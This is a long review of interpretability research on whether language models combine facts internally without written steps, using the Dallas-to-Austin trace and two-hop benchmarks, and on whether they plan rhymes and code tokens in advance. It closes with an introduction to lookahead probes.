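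On capital questions, the evidence for the second hop is stronger. When Patel and colleagues set the bridge-entity features in Gemma-2 2B to zero, the probability of the right answer fell, and when they doubled the features, it rose. This happened both on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and on prompts that it got wrong. A version of the California swap also works in models that process images as well as language. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses 40 questions about the capital of the country whose flag appears in a picture, and shows that changing only a model's representation of the country can change its final answer. In one example, the model answered a question about the Canadian flag with "Athens, Attica" instead of "Ottawa, Ontario".

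Capitals are probably a favourable case because they are among the most common facts in training text. The methods also differ. Yang and colleagues made a very small change at a single layer and position, which they note may underestimate how often models reason in two hops, while Patel and colleagues changed whole groups of features. Even so, we cannot assume that the strong dependence on Texas in the Dallas trace is typical of two-hop questions in general.

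### Why the second hop fails

Biran and colleagues propose that timing is the problem. If the first hop finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that the second hop needs. When LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer became decodable at the prompt's last token at layer 13.5. Attention has to carry information from the position where the bridge entity is decodable to the last token. At least one of three methods, which included blocking attention between the two positions, detected this transfer for 78% to 97% of correct answers, depending on the model.

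To test this, they took an activation from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, which gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. This *back-patching* corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. The figures therefore measure how often a working pair exists, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

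The timing evidence is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B, the bridge entity appeared clearly later when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The difference was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a more specific explanation, which does not depend on lateness. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, giving it every fact by itself but two-hop questions built from only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training, but it failed on the rest however long training continued.

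In the failures, the lower layers still produced a good representation of the bridge entity, but the upper layers had not learned to look up a fact from an internal representation of its subject. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying the subject and relation as activations instead of words. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions.

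This would also explain why back-patching works, since it returns the bridge entity to layers that can do the lookup. But results from a small model trained on invented facts are evidence only that such a mismatch can occur, not that it causes most failures in LLaMA or Pythia.

### Two routes at once

Studies of many prompts are least able to check the shortcut part of the Dallas account, partly because they are designed to exclude shortcuts. Before their experiments, Biran and colleagues gave each model versions of every question with a piece missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question. By the same rule, they would drop the Dallas question for any model that completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin". The sample may therefore leave out prompts on which a model uses both routes.

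Yang and colleagues counted any increase in recall or consistency as a pass, however small, so a prompt can pass both tests even if the answer comes mostly from a shortcut rather than the two-hop pathway.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of a second route. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-J, an older and weaker open model. On two-hop questions in LLaMA, the bridge entity became decodable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, the same order as in the Dallas trace. On four-hop questions, the answer became decodable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at 5.6, which could not happen if the model always worked through the hops in sequence.

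Liu and colleagues explain this as direct recall from the wording of the question, which then biases the final choice much like an intuition. They tested the influence of direct recall by corrupting activations in the early layers. In GPT-J, corrupting them at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting them at the subject of the question, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, corrupting them at the subject did more damage. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to rely more on direct recall. However, these results are averages over many questions, and they would look much the same whether a model used both routes on each question or different routes on different questions.

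Only the traces show both routes on one prompt, but they do not establish how much each route contributes. Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakens both routes, because both start from Dallas. Suppressing the Texas features leaves the shortcut in place, but setting them to a negative multiple of their values may push the model away from Austin as well as remove their support for it. Setting the features to zero, as Patel and colleagues did in Gemma, avoids that problem, but any probability the right answer keeps could come from either the shortcut or information about Texas that the transcoder failed to capture.

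The 100 Gemma graphs contain the connections needed to compare the two routes for each prompt. But Patel and colleagues' pipeline groups features by their descriptions and ignores the strength of the connections between them, so it counts how often the bridge entity appears but not how often a shortcut is also present.

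## How often models answer two-hop questions without written steps

Researchers can also ask a model thousands of two-hop questions and count the right answers, without examining its internals. The model must answer immediately, so any combining of facts has to happen in its activations. If it could write out its steps, which researchers call *chain of thought*, a two-hop question would become two easy ones, because "Texas" would already be in the text the model reads when it names the capital.

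### Scoring only the facts a model knows

A model that doesn't know where a novelist was born will fail a question about the calling code of the novelist's home country, and the failure says nothing about its ability to combine facts. *Latent composability* therefore counts only questions whose single facts the model knows:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both single facts right)

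Here are invented results for one model on six questions.

| Two-hop question | Bridge entity | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas | right | right | right |
| Calling code of the country where Chinua Achebe was born | Nigeria | right | right | right |
| Calling code of the country where Abbas Kiarostami was born | Iran | right | right | right |
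| Nobel laureate in literature for the year Julia Child was born | 1912 | right | right | wrong |
| Host country of the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born | 1984 | right | wrong | right |
| Calling code of the country where Hassan Fathy was born | Egypt | wrong | right | wrong |

The model gets four of the six two-hop questions right, an accuracy of 67%. It can recall both facts for the first four questions and answers three of those correctly, so its latent composability is 75%.

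The Olympics question is excluded because the model can't name the host of the 1984 Games. It still answered the two-hop question correctly, presumably through a shortcut. One possible shortcut links the subject directly to the answer, since Johansson is American and text about her often mentions the United States. Another links the relation to the answer. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess for any question about host countries, whatever the year.

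A model that knows both facts can still use a shortcut. The Dallas question is counted, although the model may have answered it from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Without that question, composability falls to two out of three. This 67% average doesn't show that the model got both country questions right and the one remaining year question wrong.

### Removing the shortcuts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues, who had earlier tested the two hops separately in LLaMA-2, published SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to exclude both kinds of shortcut. The questions cover 17 relation types.

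To keep models from answering by linking the subject directly to the answer, Yang and colleagues dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in a model's training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so the researchers searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion documents. They also removed questions that a model could guess from part of the wording.

A search of the proxy corpus can miss pairs that appear together in a model's actual training data. It can also count a pair that appears together only once, pages apart in a long document, even though the model may have learned nothing from it.

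Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The highest latent composability was about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 to 6% when it was a year. The models did far better when they could write out the steps, so they knew the facts and could combine them in writing.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. But with a spread this wide, any single average depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that scores 80% on country questions and 5% on year questions would average 42.5% on a test split evenly between the two, and 72.5% on a test with nine country questions for every year question.

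Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested a different group of models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on real-world questions. For each model, they drew 1,500 questions at random from the 71,569 that Biran and colleagues had collected, and scored only those for which the model knew both facts separately. Many of the models got nothing right in most question categories without written steps, but most got some questions right in at least half the categories when they could write the steps out.

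Like Biran and colleagues, they dropped any question that a model could answer with part of it missing. They didn't search for documents containing both the subject and the answer, so the models may have memorised some of the answers they got right.

### Teaching models invented facts

Invented facts offer a cleaner test. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on these chains: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

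For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, to train the models to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the single facts, each in 30 phrasings, and the test used the two-hop questions about these chains.

All four models learned the single facts and answered the test questions well when they could write out the steps. Without steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy can miss partial progress, since a model might move the right city from its fiftieth most likely answer to its second and still score zero. So the researchers also measured the *loss* for the two open models, which is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. It was nearly the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random among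 the questions, so these models had apparently made no progress.

This result counts against Biran and colleagues' idea that the second hop fails because the first finishes too late. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Llama still failed when they tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

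Llama did answer some of the test questions without written steps when the two facts of each chain always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, but they also offer a less impressive explanation, which is that training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing" when "Showing" comes shortly after "Russ" in the same text. If so, the researchers had created the equivalent of the link between Dallas and Austin.

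Accuracy also fell when facts about other couples were placed between the two facts, and with ten other couples in between it returned to chance. Sentences about the same couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Even with ten other couples in between, the loss stayed better than chance, so the model had learned something about the right answers that was no longer reflected in its accuracy.

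Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains. Attention can then reach both facts in the text, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. Even this is too hard for some models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The model has to follow one link and read off a year, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing.

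The most convincing positive result comes from a design that combines an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model about real attributes of the bridge entity, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Because Nadia is fictional, no training text could link her to Scala's creator.

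Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 question types, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. Each question combined an invented fact with a real one, so Llama recalled both facts for about 65% of the questions. If all its correct answers were to those questions, its latent composability (the share it answered correctly when it recalled both facts) was around 20/65, or 31%.

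Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining, the original training on ordinary text. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can look up a real second fact from a bridge entity it has only just learned to connect with the subject. In all 17 sets, the invented fact came first and the real one second, and they did not test the reverse order.

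That missing case is the main concern if Zhang and colleagues are right that a model can use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question only after training on other two-hop questions that use the fact in the same way. Pretraining probably provided this kind of training for a fact about Scala, through sentences that refer to the language indirectly, but it provided none for a newly invented fact about Hay's birthplace.

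*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a compatible conclusion by a different method, measuring how the number of questions and answers a transformer can learn grows with its size. The results fit the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps, but only once if it writes out the steps. One would expect a model to need a second copy if its upper layers cannot use the copy in its lower layers.

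It is unclear how far these findings apply to commercial models. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) warns that much of the evidence on how this ability emerges comes from toy models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning a real model on invented facts is closer to practice, but a few hundred facts added at the end of training may not behave like facts that appeared in thousands of contexts during training.

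### Rates for newer models

Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The bridge entity is 86 and the answer is radon. Few documents would mention Tesla's death and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be correct less than 5% of the time.

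Two settings produced quite different rates. In the plain setting, the model answers immediately after the question. In the other, the prompt adds the numbers from 1 to 300 as *filler* between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them, but it gives the model 300 or more extra positions at which to compute, without adding any layers.

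| Model | Two-hop, plain | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, plain | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

Guessing matters more for the low rates than for the high ones. If a model combines the facts on a share p of questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, then

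observed rate = p + (1 − p) g

If g is 5%, then p is about 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 60%, and only about 5% for GPT-4, which scored 9.7%.

These rates differ from latent composability because Greenblatt counted all questions, not just those whose facts the model could recall. This makes little difference for the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt describes the two-hop performance of Claude 3.5 Haiku as very low. Missing facts could be part of the reason, since it is a small model.

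The Gemini figures carry an extra risk of being inflated by hidden reasoning. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Even with these precautions, the model may have reasoned without showing it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit under 10%, partly because Gemini still failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

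The choice of facts changed the rates about as much as the filler did. On a subset of questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's rate rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's rate fell because the subset left out award winners, which Gemini is unusually good at recalling.

In a related test, Greenblatt asked models to add two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model can do them in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The facts in the two sets differed slightly, but a drop this large suggests that the difficulty is in the last step. The models could compute the sum and recall the elements, but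 they often failed to use a number they had just computed to look up another fact.

By September 2026, the most capable models had improved again. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions, with written reasoning switched off. One group of questions starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions in this group differ in how they identify the city.

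| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of the 24 questions. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two or three.

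Subramani acknowledges that this test was informal, and its percentages mean something different from Greenblatt's. A score of 62% here means that Astra answered the same question correctly in 31 of 50 attempts. The 540 answers from each model are a good measure of how reliably it answers these 24 questions, but 24 questions written by one person are weak evidence of how often it would answer two-hop or five-hop questions in general. Astra may also have skipped steps on some of them, though Subramani thinks this unlikely for most.

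It is not yet known why Astra is so much better. Subramani suspects that it is a *looped* transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once and so can retrieve facts stored in its early layers on a later pass. The idea is at least plausible, because when Zhang and colleagues ran the activations of their small transformer through the same layers twice, it could solve two-hop questions that the ordinary version could not. But Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping.

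### Comparing the rates with the Dallas trace

SOCRATES would have excluded the Dallas question, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, and a single one in the proxy corpus would have been enough to rule it out. The exclusion would have been reasonable, since Lindsey and colleagues found a direct path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside the path through Texas. The shortcut-free rates therefore describe a different kind of question from the one in the trace, and they cannot be used to estimate how often models use two steps when a shortcut is available.

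Greenblatt might also have rejected the question because its first step is too easy. The set leaves out first steps that a model can complete almost as soon as it reads the words, such as "the 17th US president", which is practically another name for Andrew Johnson. "The state containing Dallas" is arguably just as close to another name for Texas. If so, the question that Lindsey and colleagues traced had almost none of what makes a typical two-hop question hard.

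This removes most of the apparent conflict over Haiku. Haiku shows a working two-step path on the Dallas question but does very badly on Greenblatt's questions, where it might have to get from a composer's age at death to a chemical element. A mechanism can exist and still fail on most of the questions that would require it, so the Dallas trace is not evidence that Haiku is good at two-hop recall in general.

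Right answers are evidence of how the model reached them only when the test rules out other routes, such as memorised links and lucky guesses. If it does, most right answers must come from combining the facts somehow, and the rate of right answers is a rough minimum for how often the model does so. The best example is Llama's 31% on half-invented questions. Even then, only measurements inside the model can establish whether it represented the bridge entity first and then looked up the answer, as in the trace.

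The rate of correct answers is only a minimum because a model can do much of the two-step computation and still answer wrongly. In the wrong answers that Biran and colleagues examined, the first step had often worked. The second step can also partly work. When Balesni and colleagues put facts about ten other couples between the paired facts, Llama's accuracy was at chance, but its loss was still better than chance.

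Whether a computation succeeds also depends on the test conditions. Opus 4 answered 17% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly in the plain setting and 31% with filler. So for at least 14% of the questions, it had the facts and some way to combine them but failed when it had to answer immediately. Astra got the Ulm question right in 31 of 50 attempts and wrong in the other 19, with the same weights each time.

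The type of bridge entity is the best guide to how far the Texas step generalises. A US state is much more like a country than a year, because states and countries are both places with capitals, and text constantly refers to them indirectly through their cities and people. If models need practice in using an entity as a middle step, they get far more of it with places than with years. This explanation is a guess, but leftover shortcuts are unlikely to explain all the variation, because Balesni and colleagues also found large differences between types of bridge entity in the half-invented questions.

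The Dallas trace is therefore a reasonable guide to questions that go from a well-known place, through the state or country that contains it, to another well-known fact. Patel and colleagues' traces of 100 similar prompts in Gemma support this. The Dallas trace is a poor guide to questions whose intermediate answer is a year, which even the best models of 2024 almost always got wrong. Questions whose bridge entity is a state can also be hard. Greenblatt's set includes questions about the motto of the 35th state to join the union. Their second step starts from a state, as in the Dallas question, but their first requires a fact that few people or small models can recall.

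## The traced couplet and what counts as planning

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line, which Lindsey and colleagues call *planning*, or only on reaching the end, which they call *improvisation*. They expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

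### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the graph, Haiku combines meaning and rhyme before it writes any of the second line. If it improvised, it would combine them only at "starving", the last token before the rhyme. Features for rhymes with "it" are active at the end of the first line, and they activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Those features then feed into others at "starving" that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

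To find out where this matters, Lindsey and colleagues steered at one token at a time. They subtracted the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. The probability of ending on "green" rose only when they steered at the line break. This is unsurprising for the subtraction, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active nowhere else. The addition is more informative, because they could add "green" at any token, but doing so had no effect elsewhere.

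The features at the line break also affect the middle of the line. In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features support a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measures the effect on the last word in two ways. In one, the second line is kept up to and including "starving", and the paper records how likely each completion is. In the other, Haiku writes the whole second line again from the start, 500 times per experiment.

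| Change at the line break | Completions after "starving" | Last words when the whole line is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress rhymes with "it", inject rhymes with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

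Injecting "green" worked much better when Haiku could write the whole line. When the opening words were fixed, the three listed completions ending in "green" add up to 41%, and two of them add an extra noun. When Haiku wrote the whole line, 73% of the lines ended in "green", although the injection was only a third as strong. We would expect this if the feature shapes the whole line as well as its last word.

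When the start of the line was fixed, Haiku switched to "habit" after "rabbit" was suppressed. When the line was free, "habit" became less common and "it" became more common. This complicates the simplest explanation, that Haiku has two plans and uses "habit" when "rabbit" is unavailable. Even with no intervention, only 22% of the free lines ended in "rabbit". The published line was produced by taking the most likely token at each step, and its ending isn't Haiku's most common one.

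Some of the sampled lines suggest that these features also influence what a line is about. After the "green" injection, one line was "debating whether it was green or red". Without any intervention, another began "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". A poem about a carrot may well mention a rabbit. But topic alone would not explain why "habit" was active too, or why the rhyme features fed into both words.

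### The check on 25 poems

All of these figures come from one couplet. With 500 samples, the 73% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that margin applies only to this first line.

Lindsey and colleagues give no sample size for their finding of planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They did, however, inject "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n independent cases is

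p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

The unit of sampling is the poem, so n is 25 and the interval runs from 52% to 88%. Each poem seems to have received both words, which would make 50 cases (70% of 25 is not a whole number, while 70% of 50 is 35). Treating those 50 as independent would narrow the interval to 57%–83%, but two injections into the same poem probably succeed or fail together, so the wider interval is safer. It accounts only for chance in which poems were sampled, not for the choice of two concrete, easily pictured words or for how strictly the researchers counted successes. For example, one line they print among their successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit".

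The 70% measures how often Haiku writes towards a word that researchers have inserted, not how often it plans. Haiku might do this even in poems where it would not have represented a word to write towards on its own.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the same couplet with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and without a transcoder. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference between them to steer the model at the line break. "Mouse" and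 "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

These descriptions can contain false details, so the steering is the better evidence. The steering makes it less likely that the original finding was an artifact of the transcoder, but it uses the same poem, so it adds no evidence about how common planning is.

### Criteria for planning

Whether Haiku planned "rabbit" depends partly on the definition of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning a word only if a representation of that word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce the word later than the next token (*forward planning*) and to write a context that leads up to it (*backward planning*).

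The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

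The "rabbit" features meet both conditions. Suppressing them at the line break makes "rabbit" much less likely several words later and changes "like a starving" to "a powerful". Unlike "is", the word "like" is one of many that could follow "His hunger was".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little differently. Their forward planning covers a representation of any property of a later word, so a model that represents the sound "-ight" but not yet "night" or "light" is already planning. Haiku's features for rhymes with "it" would qualify even without the "rabbit" features. They call planning *successful* only if the words leading up to the later word make the planned word or property more likely. To test this, they delete the first line and the last word of the second, and check whether the model still tends to supply the right rhyme.

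"His hunger was like a starving" seems to call for an animal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched the rhyme to "ee", the most likely endings were "chimpanzee", "flea" and "monkey". So the line fits "rabbit" better than "habit". But their interventions keep the first line, so they don't measure how strongly the second line alone favors "rabbit" over "wolf" or "dog".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into two tests that can run largely automatically. Each test applies to a feature at one position when the model is about to write the next token.

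- *Future-token encoding*: the feature directly promotes a token that the model will write later. That token must be among the top few that the feature favours, out of the whole vocabulary.
- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature and letting the model continue changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and removes the future token from the output.

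If a feature passes both tests and the future token is not already in the prompt, the model is planning. If the feature encodes the future token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the model is improvising.

After Haiku has written "His hunger was", suppressing "rabbit" changes the next token from "like" to "a", changes "starving" to "powerful" and removes "rabbit", so precursor influence holds at that point. It may not hold at the start of the line, because Haiku still sometimes opened with "His hunger was" when "rabbit" was suppressed. This definition applies to planning at a particular token, so a model can be planning at "like" without having planned at "His".

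Future-token encoding is harder to judge. Lindsey and colleagues point out that early-layer features matter mostly through their effects on other features, so the words they promote directly are not very meaningful. The "rabbit" features at the line break act at least partly this way, through later features that promote the word. A feature could therefore be essential to a plan and still fail the test.

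### The same prompt in Gemma

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B, the small Google model in which other researchers reproduced the Dallas circuit. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They took their features from *sparse autoencoders*, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's output from that same output. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token text has about 40 million combinations of feature and position, too many to test one by one. For each token the model wrote, they therefore first looked for a smaller set, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations, that could recover at least 60% of the original prediction on its own. They kept the features that promoted some later token, grouped them by position and by the token they promoted, and suppressed each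 group at several strengths.

Nothing passed both tests at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them earlier did not change the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find a similar circuit in Haiku, with meaning and sound combining at the end.

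This negative result could reflect the limits of the tools. Gemma's sparse autoencoders have far fewer features than Haiku's transcoder, and they were trained on the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. They may lack a feature for a planned "habit", and the encoding test may reject a feature that works indirectly.

However, independent evidence points the same way. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used cross-layer transcoders on the base version of Gemma-2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B. In one four-line poem, Jacopin suppressed the natural rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near zero except at the last token before the rhyme, where it jumped to 46%. The paper's first version presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. A July 2026 revision corrected that because further experiments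 had found that changes at the line break had no effect in these models. An effect only at the last token before the rhyme is what we would expect if the models were improvising.

Studies that use broader definitions of planning reach different conclusions about small models. Maar and colleagues, who count a planned rhyme sound as a plan, report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds forward planning but little backward planning in couplets written by the Qwen-3 models.

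The Gemma result limits how far the Haiku finding generalises across models but does not refute it. Lindsey and colleagues claimed that a mechanism exists in Haiku, and they tested that claim by changing Haiku's activations. Their evidence still holds if a smaller model from another company solves the same task differently. However, Gemma is an actual case of a model producing a fitting rhyme with no sign of planning.

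### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues also ran their tests on short Python problems from the standard MBPP benchmark, using the first 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma solved. One problem asks for a list of pairs to be sorted by the second item in each pair. Gemma's solution contains `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 picks out the second item. While Gemma was predicting the comma after "marks", a feature active at "sorted" already promoted the "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed features promoting "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second item.

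In another problem, Gemma computed the nth tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing features for the "2" before Gemma began the formula made the model switch to a different method, which failed.

These cases pass both tests, but the features involved may not be plans. The sorting prompt contains an instruction to give the second value, so a feature that promotes "1" may represent that instruction. The feature would then lead to both the comma and the "1" without being a plan to write "1". The tests cannot easily distinguish a goal generated by the model from a requirement in the prompt. The carrot couplet is less open to this problem because its first line does not mention a rabbit.

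The pipeline labelled Gemma as planning on 13 of the 60 tasks, as improvising on 11, and as neither on the other 36. Nainani and colleagues put ambiguous cases in a "can't say" category and left them out of their figures. A case is ambiguous if the future token already appears in the prompt, as "for" did in one task, because the model may only be attending to the earlier copy. A case is also ambiguous if suppression makes the model write nonsense, because the intervention may have disrupted the model in general. In one such case, the model wrote line after line of quotation marks.

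What share of tasks involved planning depends heavily on these exclusions:

| How the 36 unlabelled tasks are treated | Share with planning |
|---|---|
| Left out | 13 of 24, or 54% |
| Counted as not planning | 13 of 60, or 22% |
| Counted as planning | 49 of 60, or 82% |

The exclusions probably skew the sample. Programs routinely reuse names, brackets and keywords from the prompt, so the rule about repeated tokens removes many of the tokens that a model writing code would benefit most from planning. The sample also contains only problems that Gemma solved, so it gives no rate for failed attempts.

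The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often still planned, but badly. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features restored the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it, though the evidence from 13 tasks is only suggestive.

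Gemma also switched between planning and improvising within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it switched. If Haiku is similarly inconsistent, that could explain some of the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word.

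## Probes for future words and tests of whether the model uses them

Researchers looking for planning in Haiku and Gemma changed features one group at a time, which limited them to a few dozen texts. A *lookahead probe* uses a model's activations at one position to predict a word that the model will write later. Probes take much less work, so a researcher can score one on thousands of texts. Researchers disagree about whether a successful prediction is evidence of planning.

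### Training and scoring the probe

The researcher lets the model continue many texts and saves its activations along the way. Each training example pairs the activation h at one position with the token that the model wrote k positions later. A linear probe converts h into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b so that the tokens the model went on to write get high probabilities. Researchers then test the probe on new texts, usually by measuring how often it ranks the right token first (top-1 accuracy) or among the first five (top-5). They normally train a separate probe for each layer and each distance k.

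An accuracy of 20% means little without a baseline. Always guessing the most common tokens, without using the activations, will sometimes be right because commas and words like "the" are so frequent. A stronger baseline uses word pairs, because "York" follows "New" so often that predicting it requires no access to a plan. Comparing positions also helps, since a plan made at the end of a line should be easier to read there than a few words later. For a property of the whole response, such as its length, the baseline should include whatever can be guessed from the prompt, since a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date from any model.

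### Preparation and by-products

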